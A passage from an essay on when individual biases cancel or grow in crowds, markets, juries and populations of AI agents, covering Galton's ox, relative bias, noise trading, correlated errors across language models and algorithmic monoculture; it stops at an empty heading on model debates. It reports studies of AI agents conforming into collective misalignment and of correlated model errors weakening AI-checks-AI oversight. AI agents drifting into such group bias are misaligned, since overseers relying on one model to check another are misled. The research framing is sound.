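# Individual Biases in Groups, Markets and Populations of AI Agents: When They Cancel and When They Grow

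## The question and how an answer is measured

People, firms and computer programs misjudge things in predictable ways. But many important outcomes, such as a jury's verdict or a share price, come from groups of them. Such an outcome can be less biased than the agents behind it, equally biased, or much more biased. Economists and psychologists have studied for decades what makes the difference, and AI researchers have recently begun to study the same question in populations of AI systems.

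Visitors to a livestock show in the west of England paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and published an analysis in 1907. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct several errors in the printed figures. The 787 legible guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, and half of them missed by 35 lb or more. Only one competitor guessed the true weight of 1197 lb, which was also the mean of all the guesses.

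During the technology bubble, the fifth of stocks on the American Nasdaq exchange with the highest prices relative to sales quadrupled in value in about two years, to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found that 53 hedge fund managers held proportionally more of these stocks than the market as a whole did. Hedge funds are private investment funds with few restrictions on how they invest, and their managers are among the most sophisticated investors, so on the textbook view they should have been selling. The managers also tended to cut their holdings of a given stock before its price collapsed, which suggests they had noticed the bubble. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) reports that Hoare's Bank in London did much the same in 1720. The bank knew that South Sea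 stock was in a bubble, bought it anyway and made money.

Arguably, nobody really knows what a technology company is worth, but a laboratory experiment can use an asset whose value is known. In *Speculating in zero-value assets*, Holzknecht, Huber and colleagues (2025) used a token that every bidder knew was worth nothing. The price started at one cent and doubled each round, and on average the bidding reached the fifth of eleven possible rounds.

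The crowd at the show came closer to the truth than all but one of its members, while the stock market moved away from it even though its best-informed traders took part. What must be true of the agents, and of how they interact, to produce one result or the other? This is the micro-to-macro question, from individual facts to aggregate ones. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, point to abundant evidence that individuals violate the rationality that economic models assume, and strong evidence that the models' aggregate predictions can hold regardless, so neither body of evidence settles the question.

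### Random error and systematic bias

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms high every morning is biased. One that reads high today and low tomorrow is noisy. Averaging a hundred readings cures the noisy scale and does nothing for the biased one. In symbols, agent *i*'s judgement is

x_i = θ + b_i + e_i

where θ is the right answer, b_i the agent's systematic lean and e_i a random error that averages zero over repeated attempts.

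Galton's ox is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The mean guess had no error, so the visitors shared no bias on that question. With only one guess per person, we can't tell a butcher who always guesses low from one who did so once, but either way the errors fell on both sides and offset each other. The case doesn't show what happens when most members share a bias, which is the harder problem.

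*Individual bias* is a systematic departure of one agent's judgement or choice from a stated standard, measured when the agent acts alone. An agent that has already heard the others is no longer a clean baseline. *Aggregate bias* is the departure of the group's, market's or population's outcome from the same standard. *Amplification* means that the aggregate bias is larger than the individual bias. *Cancellation* means that it is smaller, possibly zero.

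### Relative bias

The psychologists Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, turned this comparison into a number. They write *b* for the size of the bias among individuals and *B* for its size among groups doing the same task. Relative bias is the difference:

RB = B − b

A positive RB means that groups are more biased than individuals, a negative one that they are less so.

Suppose the law tells jurors to ignore a defendant's looks. People who judge a case alone convict 60% of the time when the photograph shows a plain defendant and 50% when it shows an attractive one, so b = 0.10. If juries convict 70% and 50% of the time, B = 0.20 and RB = +0.10: deliberation has doubled the bias. If juries convict 53% and 51% of the time, B = 0.02 and RB = −0.08. (Kerr and colleagues use the length of the whole vector of differences, which with two options multiplies all these figures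 by √2 and leaves the sign alone.)

The jurors in this example use information they ought to ignore, which Kerr and colleagues call a sin of commission. A sin of imprecision is a departure from an answer that theory supplies, such as a lopsided preference between two gambles of equal worth. A sin of omission is a failure to use information one ought to use, such as how common a disease is when judging whether a patient has it. For omissions, a larger difference between the two conditions means less bias, because it shows more use of the information, so relative bias becomes b − B. If the information moves individuals by 0.05 and groups by 0.15, then RB = −0.10 and the groups are less biased.

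The measure has two weaknesses. First, 120 people supply 120 individual judgements but only 20 six-person groups, so a study can easily detect an effect among individuals and miss an equally large one among groups. This makes groups look less biased than they are for sins of commission, and more biased for sins of omission. Second, *b* and *B* measure the size of a bias but not its direction. Kerr and colleagues accept this as a simplification, but it hides one important case, which the invented figures below show. The standard in every row is that 50% should choose option A.

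| Outcome | Agents alone choosing A | Groups choosing A | RB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 60% | 52% | −0.08 |
| Transmission unchanged | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Amplification | 60% | 75% | +0.15 |
| Creation of a bias no member had | 50% | 75% | +0.25 |
| Reversal | 60% | 40% | 0 |

RB alone can't distinguish a group that reverses its members' preference from one that reproduces it, so researchers also have to record the sign of each bias.

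All five outcomes occur. Transmission occurs when a group adopts the view of a randomly chosen member, or when nobody interacts and the biases simply add up. For example, donations to a large Dutch charity rose by about 11% after the Netherlands adopted the euro in 2002. The exchange rate was 2.20 guilders to the euro, so a donor who wanted to give the same as before but rounded the rate to two would have given 10% too much. Fehr and Tyran cite the case as a likely confusion of nominal with real amounts, in which everyone rounded the same way and the total was therefore off by the same proportion.

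Kerr and colleagues collected the experiments that compared individuals with small groups on the same bias, to see whether groups cancel or amplify it. They found fewer than 30 experiments covering 15 biases, seven of which had only one study. Groups gave more weight than individuals to sunk costs (money already spent that can't be recovered), but were less prone to attribute a person's behaviour to character when the situation explained it. On framing, where the wording of a choice sways the answer, groups were more biased than individuals in one study and less biased in another. Amplification was the most common result, but not by enough to count as a rule, and there were too few studies per bias to conclude much from the tally.

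Creation occurs when a group has a bias that none of its members has. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, illustrate this with three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's third figure equals the product of the first two, as it must. The panel then takes the median of each estimate, which gives €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion in total. But 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. If bias is measured as inconsistency between the figures, every expert has a bias of zero and the panel is off by €144 billion. Using the mean instead of the median also produces an inconsistency, though a smaller one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, observed reversal, amplification and creation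 in populations of language models that had to agree on a word.

### Five reasons to expect cancellation

Many economists have long believed that markets correct or offset individual mistakes. Fehr and Tyran list the usual arguments for this belief, each of which depends on an assumption that may not hold.

- Errors are random, so they cancel. This assumes that people miss on both sides of the right answer about equally. The biases that psychologists have catalogued in judgements of probability have a systematic pattern.
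- People learn from their mistakes. This assumes that the consequences come back to the person responsible, soon enough and clearly enough to teach something. Market experience does weaken some biases. Others, such as the failure to revise beliefs as probability theory prescribes, have survived it in experiments.
- Competitive markets work even with crude traders. Gode and Sunder filled a laboratory market with programs that bid at random, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss, and under some conditions the goods still ended up where standard theory puts them. The argument assumes that the rules of exchange can stand in for the traders' reasoning. That is plausible when each buyer knows what the good is worth to them, and much less so when the buyer means to resell, as laboratory asset bubbles in the same kind of auction show.
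- Biased agents lose their money and drop out. This assumes that bias is costly and that influence depends on wealth. No mechanism expels a shopper with inconsistent tastes from the supermarket, and in financial markets biased traders who take larger risks may earn higher returns on average.
- Rational agents set the price at the margin. A price depends on the buyers and sellers who are only just willing to trade, so biased people at the far ends of supply and demand need not affect it. This assumes that the biased do sit at the far ends, and that rational agents gain by moving the price towards the right level.

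The technology bubble is evidence on the last two. Tiger Management, the large hedge fund manager with the least exposure to technology stocks, did not survive until the bubble burst, while a portfolio mimicking the hedge funds' technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% a quarter. For a while, then, investors did better by riding the error than by acting on a correct judgement of value. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their study descriptive, more a clinical case than a formal test, and one episode cannot show how often this happens. But it does show that selection does not always favour the unbiased, and that rational traders do not always want to correct a price.

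Fehr and Tyran treat the argument about the margin as the starting point for research, which should then ask when rational agents decide the outcome and when biased agents do. Much of their answer depends on whether one agent doing more of something gives others a reason to do less of it or more.

### Why the question now arises for AI

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to which a developer has given a role, a memory and choices to make. These agents increasingly work alongside others, but developers mostly train and test them one at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) notes that evaluations of honesty, or of refusal to help with harmful requests, look at one agent dealing with one user. The micro-to-macro question here is whether good behaviour in those tests carries over to a team. A complication is that, unlike the people in a crowd, the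 agents may all be copies of one model, so their biases will tend to point the same way.

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the way biases spread and change among AI agents as mostly unexplored. Existing results show that a population does not always behave like its members, but not that it always behaves differently. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that could see one another's opinions. Some groups that started with a large majority against the model's own preference kept that majority. On the choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, groups of the same model returned to renewables from every starting point. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) gives a mathematical reason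 to expect such differences, predicting that collective bias appears only once the agents' readiness to conform passes a threshold.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a closed environment, since failures of this sort take time to build up and a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. Even this test may miss failures if it uses only one group size. In one case that Flint and colleagues studied, the reversal appeared only in populations of six or more.

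### Biased by what standard

Every figure for bias depends on the standard used to measure it. Some standards come from logic or probability theory, while others are conventions, like the rules of evidence that forbid jurors to consider a defendant's race. The figure also depends on how the individual answers are combined. The mean guess of Galton's crowd was exactly right, but the median, which Galton preferred as the democratic measure, was 11 lb too high.

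The choice of standard can also change who counts as biased. If the standard is fundamental value, meaning what an asset is worth based on the payments it will make, anyone who pays eight cents for the worthless token has overpaid. But if that buyer expects to sell it for sixteen cents in the next round, and does, it is hard to say what the mistake was, even though the price is still wrong by that standard. An aggregate can therefore depart from a standard while many of the agents who produce it are acting sensibly from their own point of view.

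A departure from the standard does not always do harm. In the study by Flint and colleagues, the bias is a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values, according to a statement from City St George's, the lead author's university. The agents earn the same reward whichever word they agree on. If rounding is what moved the Dutch donors, they gave about a tenth more than they meant to, but to a charity they had chosen to support.

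## Averaging many judgements, and the errors that survive it

The simplest crowd to analyse is one whose members never meet. Each judges alone, and somebody takes the mean of the answers, as with the guesses at the ox. The formula for judge *i*'s answer is the same as before, except that b now stands only for the bias that all the judges share:

x_i = θ + b + e_i

The term e_i covers everything else, including any lean that the other judges don't share. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s, and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. When r is 0, one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, all the judges err by the same amount.

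The mean of n answers misses the truth by b plus the mean of the individual errors. To get the variance of that second part, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The expected squared error of the average is therefore

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

A bigger crowd shrinks only the part divided by n. Suppose the judges all work from the same flattering photograph of the ox. They will tend to guess too high together, and if the next ox has an unflattering photograph, they will tend to guess too low together. Averaging removes the errors particular to each judge but not the error they share because of the photograph, which is why the r part stays. On any single question, this common error can't be distinguished from a shared bias.

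The table uses b = 3 and s = 10. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Judges | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.2 | Effective number of judges, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The effective number, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same random error. It can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.2 a hundred judges are equivalent to about five independent ones, and so are a million. The bias of 3 remains in every row, so relative bias is zero.

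We can't estimate r, the correlation between errors, from the spread of a single crowd's answers, because a common error moves all the answers together. The 787 guesses of the ox's weight had a standard deviation of 62 lb. If the errors were independent and there was no shared bias, the mean would typically miss by about 2 lb. With a correlation of 0.2 and the same visible spread, it would typically miss by about 31 lb. An exactly correct mean is much more likely in the first case, but one contest isn't enough to establish which case applies.

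### Independent biases that fail to cancel

In a market, r and b are not the only obstacles. A market adds up what people do because of their judgements, rather than averaging the judgements themselves, and this can turn independent biases with a mean of zero into an aggregate bias. *Is Noise Trading Cancelled Out by Aggregation?* (Yan, 2006) describes two ways this can happen.

One depends on how demand responds to a bias. Investors in Yan's model put this fraction of their wealth into a stock:

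(expected return − interest rate)/σ² + ½

where σ is the stock's volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its return. Suppose volatility is really 25% and the expected return is 3.125 points above the interest rate. An investor who knows this puts exactly 100% of their wealth into the stock. One who thinks volatility is 20% wants to put in 128%, borrowing the difference, and one who thinks it is 30% wants to put in 85%. Their beliefs average out to the truth, but their demands average 106%. There isn't that much stock to go round, so the price rises and later returns fall.

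This happens because demand is a convex function of perceived volatility, so underestimating volatility by five points adds more demand than overestimating it by five points removes. A concave response would push the price down instead. Mistakes about the expected return do cancel, because demand is linear in expected return.

Yan calculates that the risk premium, the extra return for holding the stock, falls from 6.25% to 4.25% if beliefs about volatility are spread evenly between 5% and 45%. That range is very wide, and for beliefs between 15% and 35% the same formula gives 5.75%. Yan accepts that investors can estimate volatility well when prices are frequent and conditions change slowly, so the effect should matter most in new industries.

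Yan's other route is through wealth. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each have $100, and the optimist wants 150% of that in a stock while the pessimist wants 50%. Together they want $200 of stock, as two unbiased investors would. If the stock rises by 20% and the interest rate is zero, the optimist has $130 and the pessimist $110. Their opinions haven't changed, so they want the same percentages as before, but these now add up to $250 of stock when only $240 exists. The optimist's bias now carries more weight, which pushes the price up further and lowers later returns. If the stock falls by 20% instead, the pessimist is richer and the price drops too far.

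Errors can also cancel in one quantity while adding up in another. Suppose two companies have unrelated returns, each with a volatility of 30%, and two investors each put all their money into the company they know. Each company gets as much capital as it would if both investors had split their money evenly, so the portfolio errors cancel. But each investor bears a volatility of 30% instead of 21%. These errors don't offset each other because both investors are taking too much risk.

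In the model economy of *Do Individual Behavioral Biases Affect Financial Markets and the Macroeconomy?*, this extra risk makes investors want more of the safe asset. Interest rates fall, the premium on shares rises, and investment and growth change. The biased investors all survive in the long run, so the effect never fades. Uppal and Bhamra (2021), in *Do the Effects of Individual Behavioral Biases Cancel Out?*, find that asset prices stay distorted whether the portfolio errors cancel or the biases behind them do.

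The amounts can be significant. *Does Household Finance Matter?* (Bhamra and Uppal, 2019) estimates the direct cost of poor diversification at about 1% a year of a household's return. The loss is four times as large when it includes the effect on how much households save and how they divide their savings. These figures come from models, though, and nobody has observed an economy without the bias for comparison.

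### A theorem in favour of cancellation

Mudekereza (2025) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion in *Aggregate Efficiency in Games*, proving that in large samples a certain class of biases almost never changes how a population behaves.

The population is very large, and each person chooses between two actions, such as getting vaccinated or not. The right choice depends partly on the share of other people taking each action, which nobody knows. Each person estimates this share from the choices of n other people, among friends or on social media. These observations may be correlated, for example because many posts repeat one story. The biases are mistakes about this correlation. The main one is correlation neglect, treating repeated information as independent. Another is the hot-hand fallacy, taking a run of independent observations as a sign that they are connected.

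If a joint distribution of n yes-or-no observations is picked at random, with all possible distributions equally likely, the probability that correlation distorts the outcome by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as n grows. The population behaves as if the observations were independent. This happens because a joint distribution has 2ⁿ − n − 1 correlations, but people in the model use only the proportion of yeses, and in a typical draw the correlations offset one another in that proportion.

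This is a narrower result than it sounds:

- "Large sample" means many observations per person. Adding more people doesn't help.
- The theorem covers mistakes about how observations are related. It does nothing about a shared mistake over what the vaccine does, which is the b of the formula.
- The proof treats all joint distributions as equally likely, or draws them from a similarly symmetric family. A typical draw then has about half the observations going each way, so a population in which nearly everyone does the same thing is already an exception.

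Mudekereza offers the theorem as a benchmark, like perfect competition in economics, and also works out a case where it fails. If every pair of observations has the same positive correlation r, the variance of the observed share approaches rθ(1 − θ) rather than zero as the number of observations grows, where θ is the true share. This is the s²r term again, for yes-or-no answers.

The damage can be large. In one of Mudekereza's examples, the benefit of an action varies evenly across people from 0 to 1, and its cost is θ⁴, where θ is the share of people who act. If everybody knew θ, 72% would act. If each person's observations are instead all copies of one another, a fraction θ of people see everyone acting, conclude that the cost is 1 and stay out. The rest see nobody acting, conclude that the cost is 0 and act. So θ must equal 1 − θ, and 50% act, however many observations each person has.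 Even these errors would cancel if the cost were θ, which is another example of Yan's point about curved responses.

So the theorem offers little reassurance where errors have a steady positive correlation. Mudekereza expects such correlation from viral campaigns and from job-referral networks in which people mostly know others like themselves. Researchers have measured it in AI models.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

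Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

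Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy in a different way. For yes-or-no questions, their measure comes down to

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, and the measure is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Across 130 models, the measure rose with capability, including between models from different developers. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

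Both measures differ from the r in the formula, which other studies report directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and judged their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

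The difficulty of the items, at least as people experience it, accounts for little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation fell to 0.06. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. Kohli estimates that human panels on the same items were worth about four to six independent judges.

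The problem looks even worse in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had a mean correlation of 0.77, which made the three together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the correlation must come from the events themselves, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster miss in the same direction. This affects people too, but the human range comes from earlier work, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

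On present evidence, mixing models from different companies helps only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of questions. The mean correlation between models was 0.46 on one set and 0.38 on the other, and it was only 0.07 and 0.02 lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family. Kohli's most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

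Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a bigger drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families and read each model's verdict off its internal activity. But the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim barely moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it went up slightly. Their formula for this rate explains why. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, it is

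p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, 13% of false claims will get past both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that share to 11%, while keeping r at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 20% reduces it to just under 10%. So someone choosing a second model as a checker may do better with an accurate one than with one from a different company.

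Even r can understate how often a large group of models fails together. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the result suggests that all the models fail on some questions in a way that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal.

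### One scoring model, many decisions

In hiring and lending, each firm makes its own decision rather than averaging its scores with those of other firms, and an applicant needs only one firm to say yes. Correlation does a different kind of harm here, because an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the others too.

Suppose ten employers use scoring models that wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants from one group and 25% from another. If the ten models make their errors independently, almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all ten employers. Even in the second group, the chance is about one in a million. If all ten employers use the same model, and it gives a person the same score each time, then all ten reject 20% of qualified applicants from the first group and 25% from the second. Each decision is equally biased in both cases, but when errors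 are independent the bias only means a few extra applications, while a shared model shuts out five percentage points more of the second group's qualified applicants than of the first's.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Employers can lose from it too, according to theory that Kim and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan and from later work. A strong applicant whom one firm overlooks is likely to find a job at another, unless every firm makes the same mistake and nobody hires them.

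Kim and colleagues tested the theory in a simulated job market with real résumés and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so these rejections may not all be errors.

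The results change when each firm has one post to fill and each person can take only one job. The number of people hired then stayed about the same, and those hired were happiest with their jobs when all the firms used a single model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms got the strongest hires by using the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike, so diversity was not always best for employers. They got the weakest hires when they all shared one randomly chosen model. Monoculture seems mostly to change who gets hired, and to make it harder for a rejected person to succeed by trying elsewhere. Making 30 applications instead of one raised the chance of a job about sevenfold when firms chose their models at random, but only about twofold when they shared a model.

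Lending adds the question of what an auditor should check. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, who work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, simulated 200 credit-scoring agents. The applicants came from two equally creditworthy groups, but one had short credit histories, so the agents' estimates for that group were less certain (0.65 against 0.30 on the simulation's scale). Each agent subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

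score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

The fairness check required an agent to treat two applicants with the same score the same way, and every agent passed it every time. But all the agents became more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses. At the initial average caution of 0.3, applicants with short histories lost about 0.1 more than the others, and at a caution of 1 they would lose 0.35 more. Over the simulation, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41.

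The simulation assumed the steady rise in caution, so the 0.41 does not estimate what happens in real lending, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues don't present it as doing so. It is also doubtful that this counts as amplification. All the agents used the same rule, so each one's own approval rates would presumably have shown much the same gap when compared by group. The check instead tested whether equal scores were treated equally, which could not reveal the penalty because it was already in the scores. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the approval gap itself and restricted a tenth of the agents whenever the gap passed 0.05, the gap stayed at 0.052.

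## Votes and discussion in groups

A jury or a cabinet can't average its members' opinions, because it has to settle on one option. Its members usually talk first, and the result depends on how the group gets from their separate views to a decision. In 1973 the psychologist J. H. Davis proposed describing this step with a *social decision scheme*, a rule that takes the members' initial views and gives the probability that the group ends up with each option. The rule covers everything that happens between the first opinions and the decision, so if the smaller side always gives in to the larger one, the group follows majority rule even if nobody votes. Kerr and colleagues based their analysis of group bias on social decision schemes.

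Suppose five people choose between two options, and each of them, alone, picks the biased option with probability p = 0.60. If they form their views independently, the probability that exactly k of the five start out in favour of it is

C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of five. To get the group's bias, multiply each of these probabilities by the chance that a group with that split chooses the biased option, then add up. The table does this for four rules.

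| Members who first favour the biased option | How often this happens | Majority rule | Proportional rule | Equal chances | One unbiased member persuades the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 35% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 26% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Group picks the biased option** | | **0.68** | **0.60** | **0.53** | **0.08** |

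If the biased option is wrong, majority rule raises the bias from 0.60 to 0.68. With the same people, a rule under which one correct member persuades everyone cuts it from 0.60 to 0.08.

Majority rule has the most empirical support of the four rules. Researchers have found it, or similar rules such as a two-thirds majority, in group decisions about attitudes, bets and jury verdicts. No study has found groups that follow the proportional rule exactly, and Kerr and colleagues use it as a baseline because it reproduces the members' bias unchanged. The equal-chances rule, under which any option with at least one supporter is as likely to win as any other, seems rare. It may apply when members care little about the answer or a lot about getting along. All four rules treat members alike, although real committees often give confident members more weight.

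### What majority rule does to a bias

Majority rule widens the lead of the more popular choice, for the same reason that a coin weighted to land heads 60% of the time is almost certain to show more heads than tails in a thousand flips. Kerr and colleagues cite the 1992 American presidential election, in which Bill Clinton led by 6 percentage points among voters but by 37 points in the electoral college, where nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins the state.

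The best-known result about majorities is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each member of a group is independently right with a probability above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time in a group of five, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

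The theorem also implies that when a bias is strong enough to mislead most members, adding members makes the group more reliably wrong. If each member is right only 40% of the time, those majorities are right 32%, 25% and 2% of the time. Both halves of the theorem assume that members err independently, which copies of one model are unlikely to do.

A different calculation applies when the bias consists of using information that people should ignore. Suppose an irrelevant fact raises the share of jurors who would convict from 50% to 60%. Under majority rule, the share of five-person juries that convict rises from 50% to 68%, so a shift of 10 percentage points among jurors becomes 18 points among juries. If the evidence is much stronger and the same fact raises the share of jurors from 85% to 95%, the share of juries rises from 97.3% to 99.9%, a shift of less than 3 points. The jurors are equally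 biased in both cases, but majority voting nearly doubles the bias in the first and removes about three quarters of it in the second.

The slope of the majority curve shows where the change happens. For five members, a small shift in individual opinion moves the group by

30p²(1 − p)²

times as much. This is 1.9 when opinion is evenly split, and it falls below 1 when p is under 24% or over 76%. With 11 members the slope at the middle is 2.7, and the range in which biases grow narrows to between 29% and 71%. Two studies of the same bias, with the same kind of people, could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one used a more one-sided case.

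How a researcher measures bias can also reverse the conclusion about whether groups are more biased than individuals. Kerr and colleagues imagine testing members of Gamblers Anonymous on a choice between a risky and a safe option of equal expected value. Suppose 80% of them take the risk when the wording stresses gains and 90% when it stresses losses. Groups of five under majority rule would then take it 94% and 99% of the time. If bias is the distance from the 50% expected of someone indifferent between the options, the loss wording gives individuals a bias of 40 percentage points and groups a bias of 49. But if bias is the difference between the two wordings, it falls from 10 points for individuals to 5 for groups.

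### Juries

Kaplan and Miller had people read about a trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, mock jurors judged the defendant guiltier when the obnoxious lawyer was his own. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of 12, this effect was gone. Kaplan argued that jurors know they should ignore such things, so they talk about the evidence, which dilutes the prejudice they came in with.

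Kerr and colleagues noted that this study was an exception, because most experiments on legally irrelevant information had found that deliberation strengthened its effect. They also noted that Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak. That would have put opinion near the ends of the scale, where majority rule shrinks a bias even if jurors don't correct one another.

The two explanations make different predictions for a closer case, and Kaplan helped test them. In *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999) exposed mock jurors to prejudicial publicity before a trial. One version of the case had a moderate conviction rate and the other had an extreme rate. Juries were more biased than jurors in the moderate version and less biased in the extreme one, as the majority-rule analysis had predicted. If discussion generally removed the effect of irrelevant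 information, juries should have been less biased than jurors in both versions.

This explains some, but not all, of the contradictions in the literature. Kerr and colleagues concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the type and size of the bias, on members' initial opinions and, most of all, on how the group reaches its decision. Group size mostly affects how large the difference is, and seldom its direction. They also allow that biasing information may change the decision rule itself, in which case the individuals' biases are not enough to predict the group's decision.

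### When one member can persuade the rest

If groups always followed the rule in the last column of the table, which psychologists call "truth wins", discussion would greatly reduce bias. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found that groups do follow it on problems such as simple mathematics, but only under demanding conditions. Members must share a way of judging answers and have enough information to find the right one. Members without the right answer must be able to recognise it when they hear it, and whoever has it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

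"Truth" here means whatever the group finds convincing, which can be the biased answer. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins gave four-person groups problems that invite the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Groups made the error 58% of the time when three members had avoided it on their own, and 73% of the time when only one had. Even when all four members had been right, the group made the error in 37% of cases, although there were only 16 such cases. Based on the counts for each split, the error appeared in about 66% of individual answers and 73% of group answers.

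Majority rule can't produce this pattern, since three members with the right answer were losing to one with the wrong answer. The wrong answer was apparently easier to argue for. Discussion is therefore most likely to help on problems where a correct argument sounds correct to people who haven't thought of it. It may help less with many of the biases that psychologists study, which interest them because the mistake is so appealing.

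### Hawkish biases in foreign policy

Small groups of advisers make many decisions about war and peace, so their biases are unusually important. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that may make leaders more warlike: the tendencies to take more risks when facing losses, to read a harmful act as deliberate, and to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation).

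*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants decided alone and others first deliberated in online chatrooms. Some groups had members of equal status, while others had a leader who decided after hearing from advisers. Groups were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and neither structure reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones but had a slightly higher risk of failing to agree.

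Majority rule would give this result only if opinions happened to sit near the points where it neither increases nor reduces a difference. It seems more likely that the groups followed something closer to the proportional rule, or that persuasion and majority pressure shifted opinions in different directions, but the equality doesn't show which. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea for decision-making. It also challenges the view that psychology explains little about foreign policy because individual biases cancel out in committees.

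### Debates among language models

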